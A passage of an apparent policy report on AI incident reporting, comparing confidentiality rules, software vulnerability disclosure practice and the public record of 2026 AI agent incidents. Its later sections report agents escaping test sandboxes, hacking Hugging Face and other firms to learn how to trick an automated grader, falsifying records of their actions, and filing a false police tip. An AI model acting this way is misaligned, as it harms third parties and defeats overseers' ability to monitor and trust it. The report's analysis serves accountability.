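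### Employees and companies behave differently

An AI developer is more like a medical device company such as Medtronic than like a pilot. A pilot who admits a mistake may lose her job, and if she says nothing, often nobody will find out. A company has lawyers, a legal duty to report, and employees who might reveal what it conceals.

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found strong reasons to protect individual employees but little research on whether mandatory reports from companies should be anonymous. They classify companies' mandatory reports on nuclear plants, aircraft accidents, pesticides and medical devices as leading to some disclosure to the public or the people affected. These industries evidently collect such reports without keeping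 them completely secret, though confidentiality may still improve the reports.

NASA's aviation reporting system has also proved hard to copy. NASA runs a similar system for American railroads that also emphasizes confidentiality, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Unions also help run some of aviation's other reporting programs, and AI workers have almost no unions.

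Clear legal duties seem to matter more to companies than confidentiality does. Some American states used to excuse companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that companies didn't report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key, which made the encryption worthless. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

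AI developers have a similar choice in doubtful cases. Larkfield has much more freedom to decide whether a model's deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk, or how much to write about two failed tests, than to decide whether a broken arm is an injury. Confidentiality is therefore likely to affect reports of near misses, and the detail in reports of harm, more than the number of serious accidents that companies report.

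Confidentiality alone may not change Larkfield's decision, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the company has a doubtful near miss, a lawsuit would cost it $5 million, and the fine for not reporting is $1 million. The probabilities are invented.

| Rule | Chance that filing leads to a lawsuit | Expected cost of filing | Chance that officials catch a failure to report | Expected fine for silence |
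|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | 10% | $500,000 | 5% | $50,000 |
| Public records exemption | 2% | $100,000 | 5% | $50,000 |
| Exemption and privilege | 0.5% | $25,000 | 5% | $50,000 |
| Exemption and better detection | 2% | $100,000 | 20% | $200,000 |

The exemption cuts the expected cost of filing by 80%, but silence is still cheaper. Either adding a privilege or catching more of the companies that stay silent would make reporting cheaper than silence. Real companies also care about their relations with officials, and some will report because their engineers think it right. But the example suggests that inspections and whistleblower protections can produce some of the reporting that people expect from confidentiality, without hiding anything from the public.

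### Lawsuits and shareholders

A public records exemption protects a company from lawsuits mainly by keeping people from learning that they have a claim. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on conversations with ChatGPT. An earlier report of a similar failure could show such a family that the company knew of the danger. If the report is secret, the family may never sue. Once they do sue, the exemption does little to protect the company, as in the warehouse case.

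Wei and Heim warn that firms worried about litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves everyone, including the firms, with less to learn from. They also note that manufacturers have used protective orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. So even if a confidential report leads to a lawsuit, the public may still learn nothing about the incident.

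Companies listed on American exchanges, such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, also have duties to investors. Since December 2023 they have generally had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. No equivalent rule covers an AI model that misbehaves without compromising the company's own computers, but general securities law forbids misleading statements. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for describing security failures as a possible risk when it already knew of a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network.

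State confidentiality doesn't override these duties. If Larkfield were a listed company and told California about a serious loss of control in June, it couldn't safely tell investors in July that such a failure was merely possible. Shareholders who sued could use the June report to prove what the company knew. Its lawyers would check that the two documents were consistent, and the easiest way to make them consistent would be to keep both vague.

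NASA's method of removing names wouldn't help much either, because there are so few frontier developers.

### No AI law gives the company NASA's protection

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions confidentiality and limited immunity as ways other industries encourage reporting. The California Legislature adopted only confidentiality, so the attorney general can still use a report against the company that filed it. Illinois's act and the EU AI Act don't bar such use either, and New York's doesn't appear to. The White House task force reportedly urged leniency in November, but that would depend on each agency's cooperation.

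European companies have one limited defense. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission can make a company supply facts but can't make it admit that it broke the law. If the same principle applies to AI incidents, Larkfield would have to report the two failed tests but would not have to admit that ignoring them was illegal. American companies lack even this protection, because the constitutional right against self-incrimination belongs only to individuals.

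Lawmakers could restrict how incident reports are used without making them secret. Since 1910, American railroads have had to report accidents to the federal government, and the law forbids anyone to use those reports in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Regulators still publish the accident data, so an injured passenger can read what the railroad reported, but she has to prove her case with other evidence.

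Deciding how much such a restriction should cover is difficult. If it covered only the report, California could still penalize Larkfield by obtaining the original test results. If it also covered information derived from the report, as the FAA's rule does, Larkfield could protect itself by reporting the problem before anyone else found out. The FAA's rule limits that danger by excluding accidents and crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect reports of near misses but leave the company fully liable once somebody gets hurt. Wei and Heim say experts agree that near misses should not lead to punishment.

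## Lessons from software vulnerability disclosure

Software companies, like AI developers, dislike publicizing their mistakes. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and agrees to keep quiet until there is a fix or a deadline passes. This gives the company a head start on attackers but doesn't let it keep customers uninformed indefinitely.

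### From a private report to a public advisory

Finders usually write directly to the vendor, the company that makes the product. If the vendor doesn't answer, or several vendors share the flaw, they can ask for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that the US government funds. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes roughly these steps:

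1. A researcher reports the flaw privately.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to help. If it does, it contacts the vendor, which checks the report for itself.
3. The vendor writes and tests a patch. CERT/CC can help, and it also warns companies that build the faulty component into their own products.
4. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet until an agreed date. This period is the embargo.
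5. CERT/CC publishes an advisory.

CERT/CC starts planning the advisory while the vendor is still working on the patch, so a vendor can't delay publication by ignoring the report.

An advisory typically names the product and the affected versions, describes what an attacker could do, and tells customers how to protect themselves. Most carry a CVE number, an identifier that shows when two reports concern the same flaw. CERT/CC leaves out exploits, which customers rarely need in order to install a patch. Government Technology reported this policy as early as 2000.

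### Forty-five days or ninety

In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the flaws | Mostly outside researchers | Google's own staff |
| Deadline | 45 days, negotiable | 90 days |
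| If the vendor patches in time | Publishes on the agreed date | Publishes details 30 days after the patch reaches users |
| If the vendor misses the deadline | Publishes anyway | Publishes anyway |
| Early notice that a flaw exists | Not part of the policy | Within about a week of the report |

Both policies allow some flexibility. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* permits earlier or later disclosure if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the fix requires changing an established standard. CERT/CC may also publish early if, for example, a vendor doesn't respond, acts in bad faith or denies that the flaw exists, so a vendor that stalls can end up with less than 45 days.

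Project Zero added the early notice in July 2025. Willis (2025) explained in the announcement that a flaw in a chip or its driver often stays open long after the chip maker has fixed it, because companies that use the chip haven't yet added the fix to their products. Users are safe only once they install the final update. The notice alerts everyone in that chain that an update should be coming.

The notices in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* contain little. One entry lists a flaw in Apple's "Image Frameworks" that Project Zero reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. An attacker learns that Apple's image software has at least one undisclosed flaw, which any competent attacker would already have assumed. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the change. The obvious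 drawback is that users can't tell from an entry whether to worry.

Project Zero publishes a notice with the date of every vulnerability report within a week of making it. An AI authority could easily do the same, but the European Commission wouldn't even disclose when OpenAI had reported the wiki incident.

### What deadlines do to patches and attacks

A public disclosure deadline may make vendors patch sooner, but it may also expose customers to attack before a patch exists. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and several co-authors studied both effects in the 2000s.

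*An empirical analysis of software vendors' patch release behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, it would take about 69 days to reach an even chance of a patch. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would take about 27 days. Vendors also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had published, which suggests that a respected coordinator adds pressure. The true effect of disclosure may be smaller, because some flaws become public when attackers start using them, and vendors would hurry to patch those anyway.

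*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) uses a mathematical model to explain why software vendors usually patch later than would be best for society. Vendors don't bear all the losses their customers suffer. Shortening the period of secrecy pushes them to patch sooner. In the model, giving them longer doesn't always produce a better patch.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that flaws attracted more attacks on average once they were both public and patched than while they were secret. Patching a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. Attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old version of the program with the new one, and many customers take weeks to install the patch. The study of diffusion mentioned earlier also found that publication changes when attacks happen.

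This delay mostly disappears when an AI developer runs a model on its own computers. Larkfield can change its chatbot's filter for every customer in one night. Such fixes are rarely complete, but an authority could still reasonably publish details sooner than the 30 days Project Zero waits after a fix.

Attackers have also become much faster. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, counted 432 newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2025. Attacks on about 32% of them had begun on or before the day the flaw received its public CVE entry, compared with 24% in 2024. Publication can't have caused attacks that came before it, so that figure is mostly evidence that secrecy does not reliably prevent attacks.

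AI is likely to shorten the interval further. In August 2025, security researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet described an AI system that turned published flaws into working exploits in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar each. If attackers can do this from the patch alone, withholding the technical details for 30 days protects customers less than it used to. A long embargo before the patch is also riskier, because someone else is more likely to find the flaw before the vendor fixes it.

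### Europe's reports of flaws under attack

Voluntary disclosure does not guarantee governments a role. Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has applied since September 11, 2026, gives them one by requiring manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. By December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

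In October 2023 more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the draft of this rule. They objected that dozens of agencies would hold a current list of unpatched flaws, which would be a tempting target for hackers and which the agencies might use for surveillance. They also warned that researchers might stop reporting flaws to vendors if they knew the government would hear within a day. The experts asked that the rule require reports only after a fix was available, and that it ban using the information for intelligence or attacks.

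The EU kept the 24-hour deadline but added safeguards. In the 72-hour notice, the manufacturer has to describe only the "general nature" of the flaw and the exploit. It can also mark how sensitive the information is, and the national team can withhold the details from its counterparts in exceptional cases. ENISA has to protect the reporting platform and tell the national teams about any breach.

These measures address much of the objection about hackers. The rule covers only flaws that at least one attacker already has, and anyone who stole the early notices would still have to work out the exploit. The measures do less to address surveillance, because the act lacks the explicit ban the experts wanted.

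AI incident reports may be a richer target, because those filed under the EU's Code of Practice include the inputs that caused the failure.

### China's 48-hour rule

China's regulations on software flaws, which took effect in September 2021, show what can happen when intelligence services are among those who read the reports. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, whether or not a patch exists. Researchers generally can't publish a flaw before the vendor has fixed it, and they can't give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the vendor.

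The ministry has enforced the duty to report. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of a vast number of programs. The engineer followed good coordinated disclosure practice by reporting the flaw to the volunteers who maintain Log4j. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

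In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, some of which have links to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained part of an increase in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws, but its evidence was mainly the timing, and other things could have caused the increase. Cary and Del Rosso's evidence is stronger. It shows that intelligence officers could obtain the reports, but not which attacks came from them.

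The lesson for AI reporting is about onward sharing. California's officials can forward incident reports to the federal government without conditions, and US guidance from October 2026 invites companies to report directly to the NSA. A report containing a working attack on a model used abroad would interest both the agency's spies and the staff who protect government networks.

### AI flaws that affect several developers

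Researchers who find a flaw in an AI model have no reporting process as orderly as CERT/CC's. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations. They started from the premise that AI reporting is neither streamlined nor compatible between organizations, citing *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with the same lead author.

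The 12 reporting systems differ widely. OpenAI's form for security flaws has seven fields, while one run by MITRE, a nonprofit that also manages CVE numbers, has 53. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations.

The gap matters most for what Longpre and colleagues call universal flaws, which affect many models at once. Researchers who asked them where to report such flaws were often told to fill in a different form for every company. There is little evidence that developers pass these reports to competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who tells only Larkfield may therefore leave every other developer exposed, and Larkfield has a commercial reason not to warn them.

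Longpre and colleagues built a tool that turns one form into a report that computers can sort and sends it to any developers, agencies and databases the researcher selects. Like the European experts, they recognized that a central collection of unfixed AI flaws would attract attackers. The tool therefore keeps no copy by default, which protects the information but means the tool can't be used to follow up with a developer that fails to respond. Reports have no embargo or deadline unless the researcher or a recipient sets one.

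Sending evidence of some AI flaws can be dangerous. For example, a researcher who reports that an image generator produces sexual images of children may commit a crime by attaching one. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this. The new tool includes a question about such material at the start and directs people to the proper authorities.

### What carries over to incident reports

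Longpre and colleagues distinguish an incident from a flaw, which is a set of conditions that allows a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. In the invoice fraud, the incident was the theft from the hospitals, and the flaw was in Larkfield's filter, which is the kind of problem coordinated disclosure is designed to address.

Disclosure deadlines would work well for the technical part of an incident report. Larkfield could improve the filter during the embargo, and the deadline would push it to do so quickly. But a deadline for incident reports would need a different source of authority. Project Zero can threaten to publish because it found the flaw and has no obligation to the vendor. An AI developer usually discovers its own incident and reports it to officials, who may have a duty of secrecy. Nobody is then both able and free to publish on day 45, so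 lawmakers would have to set the deadline in law.

A coordinator would be useful too, especially for attacks that work on several companies' models. CERT/CC can ask vendors awkward questions without frightening them because it isn't their regulator. California's Office of Emergency Services has some of that independence, but SB 53 doesn't task it with warning rival developers. CERT/CC, MITRE and CISA have begun to handle AI flaws, and Longpre and colleagues think AI researchers should use these organizations more.

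Identifiers are probably the easiest part of software vulnerability disclosure to copy. Larkfield may have to report the same event to several authorities, and each could count it separately in its statistics. A shared number would let readers see that the entries describe one event, without naming the company. The number would also need to be paired with a precise description of the system. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, and how and where the user reached it, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

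The software disclosure process is a poor fit for the rest of an incident report because an incident has victims. A software customer may lose nothing if CERT/CC waits 45 days to publish a flaw, provided no attacker finds it in the meantime. The hospitals, however, have already paid the invoices and need to know within days to have much chance of stopping the transfers.

Someone may also be responsible for an incident. Software advisories seldom cover who wrote the faulty line or whether a manager ignored a warning, because customers can install a patch without knowing either. If an incident scheme copied this format, its reports would explain the failure but omit Larkfield's two failed tests of the stop command, which victims and regulators need to know about.

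### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published describes a staged disclosure with no deadline. Current incident laws probably wouldn't require this disclosure. The discoveries injured nobody and no model escaped control, so they don't appear to fit any of SB 53's four types of critical safety incident.

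| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| "Recent months" | US government | The weaknesses, which the companies say they reported promptly |
| December 2 | The public | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use |
| By December 3 | Cloudflare, a large internet company | Enough for its chief executive to call the matter urgent |
| By December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Enough to call the discovery new and valid |
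| December 5 | The public | Which companies made the discoveries, and that the newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected |

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency heard from its American partner through classified channels. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who said his company had been briefed but couldn't yet share all the details.

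The companies are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery, and neither they nor the agencies have named the algorithms. The public therefore has less information than a Project Zero notice contains. Apple's customers can look up which product has a flaw and when Apple heard about it, but in this case a hospital's IT administrator knows only that something in common use is weaker than people thought.

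There are good reasons for this much secrecy. No one can patch a mathematical weakness, so every affected organization has to move to different algorithms, which can take years. Publishing the method now would help attackers long before most defenders could switch. Skilled attackers would know where to search from the algorithm's name alone. Anthropic was much more open in July about two earlier results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the AES cipher, because neither attack affected any system in use.

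Two companies independently found weaknesses, and they acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Others may well make the same discoveries. How long secrecy will help is therefore uncertain, which is a strong argument for telling people to start acting at once.

The agencies did this on December 2, but not very clearly. The NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their migration immediately. These statements are compatible, since a migration that takes years has to start before the danger arrives. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, plunged.

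Experts tried to guess what had been withheld. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, had been "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than the public does. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected these clues and warned that frightened organizations might rush the change and take important systems offline. If the guesses are right, withholding the name kept it from ordinary administrators more effectively than from capable attackers.

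Outsiders can check very little of the companies' account. They can see whether Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems by mid-2027, as promised, but they can't judge how severe the weaknesses are. They also can't tell whether the companies told the government promptly, because the companies won't give the dates. Giving the dates would probably not help anyone attack an algorithm, although it might reveal something about the progress of the unreleased models.

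Google tried to solve this problem in March 2026, when it found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break a form of elliptic curve cryptography. It published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove they have a solution without revealing it. The attempt failed, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan showed that the proof system would also accept false claims, including an attack that performed none of the necessary logical operations. The algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. The method could still work with a sounder proof, but the joint statement doesn't include one.

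Independent experts could check the findings privately instead. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, already offers advice on how to disclose a break. It could read the withheld work and publish its opinion of the severity, much as CERT/CC verifies a report before contacting a vendor. Soghoian understands that the outsiders who know the details have had to promise secrecy, so the companies and the government would have to agree on what the panel could say.

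The government's role is awkward, as in China, because the NSA evidently has the details and might want to use the weaknesses against foreign targets before they are repaired. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about them, which only people with access to classified information can confirm or rule out. The United States has an internal process for deciding whether to reveal flaws that its agencies find, but he thinks it favors secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. However, the NSA publicly urged people to abandon the vulnerable systems, which makes the weaknesses less useful for spying.

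The usual deadlines would be too short here. Counted from the announcement on December 2, CERT/CC's deadline would expire on January 16, 2027, and Project Zero's on March 2, possibly before the two companies had finished protecting themselves. Britain aims to move its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. CERT/CC's exception for changes to an established standard seems to fit this case exactly, but it only allows a later date, and Anthropic and OpenAI haven't set one.

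## What the public learned about the 2026 AI agent incidents

The companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses told the US government before they told the public. However, the public read about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face four days before OpenAI realized that its own models were probably responsible. Most of what people know about that incident, and about similar ones at Anthropic, came from victims or companies that chose to publish.

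### From Hugging Face's notice to OpenAI's report

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. The models got out of the environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into part of Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them cheat on the test.

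Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, was the first public account of the intrusion, which the company had stopped and reported to law enforcement. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but not whose model it was. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model without safeguards. Both guesses implied a deliberate attacker, and only OpenAI had the evidence to correct them.

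OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal alert on July 19 led its staff to some Hugging Face login credentials a day later. Hugging Face recognized two of them from its own investigation. The companies found the cause by privately comparing details that neither would have wanted to publish.

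On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and called its findings preliminary. Other AI executives wanted more information. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the 23-page report from Hugging Face, the victim, with OpenAI's short update. The update revealed that the models had used accounts on four other services. OpenAI didn't name them but said it was notifying their owners directly.

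The most damaging facts took longer. OpenAI staff revealed at Black Hat, a security conference, that the activity leading up to the break-in had begun in May, according to an August article in Fortune (2026). The technical report followed on August 26 and listed several missed warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent reached the internet without permission | The report describes no shutdown |
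| June 27 | An alert about suspicious activity during a hacking test | Advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal system | Took the system offline, then resumed hacking tests on July 7 |

The models got out again on July 8. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Like Larkfield's two failed tests, these dates matter mainly to people judging a company's conduct. OpenAI published them voluntarily, which suggests that companies will sometimes release embarrassing facts without being forced to. But it did so five weeks after its first statement, and after its own staff had already made the May activity public.

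### Below California's threshold

On August 10, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident did not apply because nobody had died or been injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

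That second reason is open to argument, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Sixteen days after Snow testified, outside investigators publicly reported that agents had tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. The falsification may still not be reportable, because the agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated grader and not OpenAI's staff. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to explain to the state why it decided not to report.

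The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A developer's silence could mean that it had no reportable incidents, interpreted the definition narrowly, or broke the law.

A reporting threshold can therefore keep more from the public than a confidentiality clause does. If SB 53 had covered the break-in, the Office could have kept OpenAI's report confidential, but it would still have had the incident to review and count in its first aggregated report. As things stand, the aggregated report could omit the best-known AI incident of 2026 even if officials withhold nothing.

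KQED notes that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. According to Fischer and Presta, the EU's AI Office judged the report it received from OpenAI insufficient and opened an investigation. They consider it unclear whether the AI Act required a report at all.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records, with little success, according to Mission Local. Bonta can issue subpoenas, while individual members of Congress can only request records unless a committee compels their release. But an attorney general usually keeps evidence confidential while a case is open, so what Bonta learns may not reach the public for years.

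### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate at its offices for six days. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

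The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI said in July that the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions, and in its August report it again described agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could trick it. This matters to other developers because protecting the answers better wouldn't remove an agent's reason to attack the grader. The public would probably not have learned of the investigators' explanation if OpenAI had been the only source.

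OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but the agreement limited their work in several ways.

| | What the investigators could do | What they couldn't do or didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| **Period** | Study June 26 to July 13, concentrating on the final week | Cover the May activity or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems |
| **Subject** | Explain how the agents behaved and reasoned | Assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned fixes |
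| **Publication** | Describe the scope and terms of their work | Publish other non-public information if OpenAI redacted it |

METR (2026) notes that OpenAI chose the dates. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free AI model use. This could give readers some reason for caution, though METR disclosed the free use and says it follows its standard policy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the investigation but told Mission Local that it left open what OpenAI knew and when. The chronology in OpenAI's own report covers part of that question, but the investigators didn't see the report before it was published, and checking it was outside the scope of their work. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. Because OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, OpenAI might claim that some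 of that work is privileged.

One feature of the agreement worth copying is the investigators' statement, at the top of their report, that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. Readers learned whether the redactions mattered from people who had seen the missing material, whereas SB 53 lets a developer describe and justify its own redactions.

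### Anthropic's disclosure and the Philadelphia tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, covers less serious behavior. Its models had submitted forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic considered the practical impact minimal. It left out the names of the organizations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly at their request. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have.

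The organizations' request suggests that victims, as well as developers, may want to keep facts about an incident from the public. A government office, for example, may not want the public to know that an AI model got past its controls. If lawmakers let affected parties veto publication, those parties could use the veto to protect their reputations.

The Philadelphia police, by contrast, issued a public statement about their case. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on the department's site for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a real case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Officers found it in the site's records only after Anthropic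 told them where it had come from.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Time since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model submits the tip | July 18 | – |
| Anthropic detects it | Late September | About 10 weeks |
| Anthropic tells the police | October 7 | 81 days |
| Anthropic publishes its report | October 9 | 83 days |

The police criticized what they called a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, according to Hoefer. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about it. A deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, would not have shortened those ten weeks. A 72-hour limit after discovery could have shortened only the last week or two, by requiring Anthropic to tell the police sooner.

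CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the department on October 7 that it would publish that Friday. This gave the police two days to find the record and prepare a response. Telling them first was sensible because they didn't have to learn about the false tip from a journalist.

The visa applications took longer to become public. Hoefer writes that the model filed 20 incomplete applications on a State Department website in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

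### Who received what, and why

The table compares how information about the two cases reached four audiences. "None" means that no AI incident law clearly required the disclosure. Other laws may have applied, and Hugging Face said it would contact anyone whose data was affected "as required".

| | Regulator or other authority | Affected party | Outside reviewer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face: what they received** | The EU's AI Office got a report it found insufficient. California said no report was due. | Hugging Face learned whose models had broken in | METR and Redwood staff got transcripts and access to OpenAI's staff | A notice from the victim, a statement from OpenAI and two detailed reports |
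| **When** | EU: by mid-October | July 20 | Before August 26 | July 16, July 21 and August 26 |
| **Duty** | EU: Article 55, if it applied | None | An agreement with OpenAI | None |
| **Anthropic: what they received** | The White House got a briefing on cases involving government agencies | Philadelphia police learned that a model had sent the tip | No outside review reported | A report without the organizations' names, and a police statement |
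| **When** | By October 9 | October 7 | – | October 9 |
| **Duty** | None | None | – | None |

No AI law compelled any of the disclosures in the public columns, and no confidentiality clause blocked any of them. OpenAI and Anthropic decided what to publish and when, although Hugging Face and the police could speak independently once they knew something had happened.

### Incidents that came out later

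On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during hacking tests, after a misunderstanding with an outside contractor left the test environments connected to the internet. The earliest break-in was in April. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the three companies had noticed at the time. If Anthropic had never looked, or had looked and said nothing, the victims might never have exposed the incidents.

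Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth break-in, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found it and other missed transcripts in August while gathering files for METR, so an outside review was partly responsible for the discovery. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. The public learned of the January break-in on September 9, about eight months after it happened.

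Journalists uncovered other incidents. In late July OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of the German wiki, which had begun in May. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

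In July KQED warned that silence from Google, Meta and other developers didn't prove that their models had stayed contained. By November Google and Meta had both acknowledged incidents. The number of incidents a company publishes therefore depends partly on how hard it searched and how willing it was to disclose what it found, so a developer that publishes four break-ins may have safer models than a competitor that publishes none.

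### Would private reporting have produced more?

Companies might have reported earlier and more fully if they could have done so in confidence. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the four companies shared extensive non-public information and that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done. This is good evidence that developers will tell a trusted outsider things they haven't made public.

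On July 5, before the break-in, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system. The next day, it told the maker of the affected software about the flaw the agents had used, as coordinated disclosure prescribes. OpenAI had no equally familiar place to report the agents' behavior, which was arguably the more important warning.

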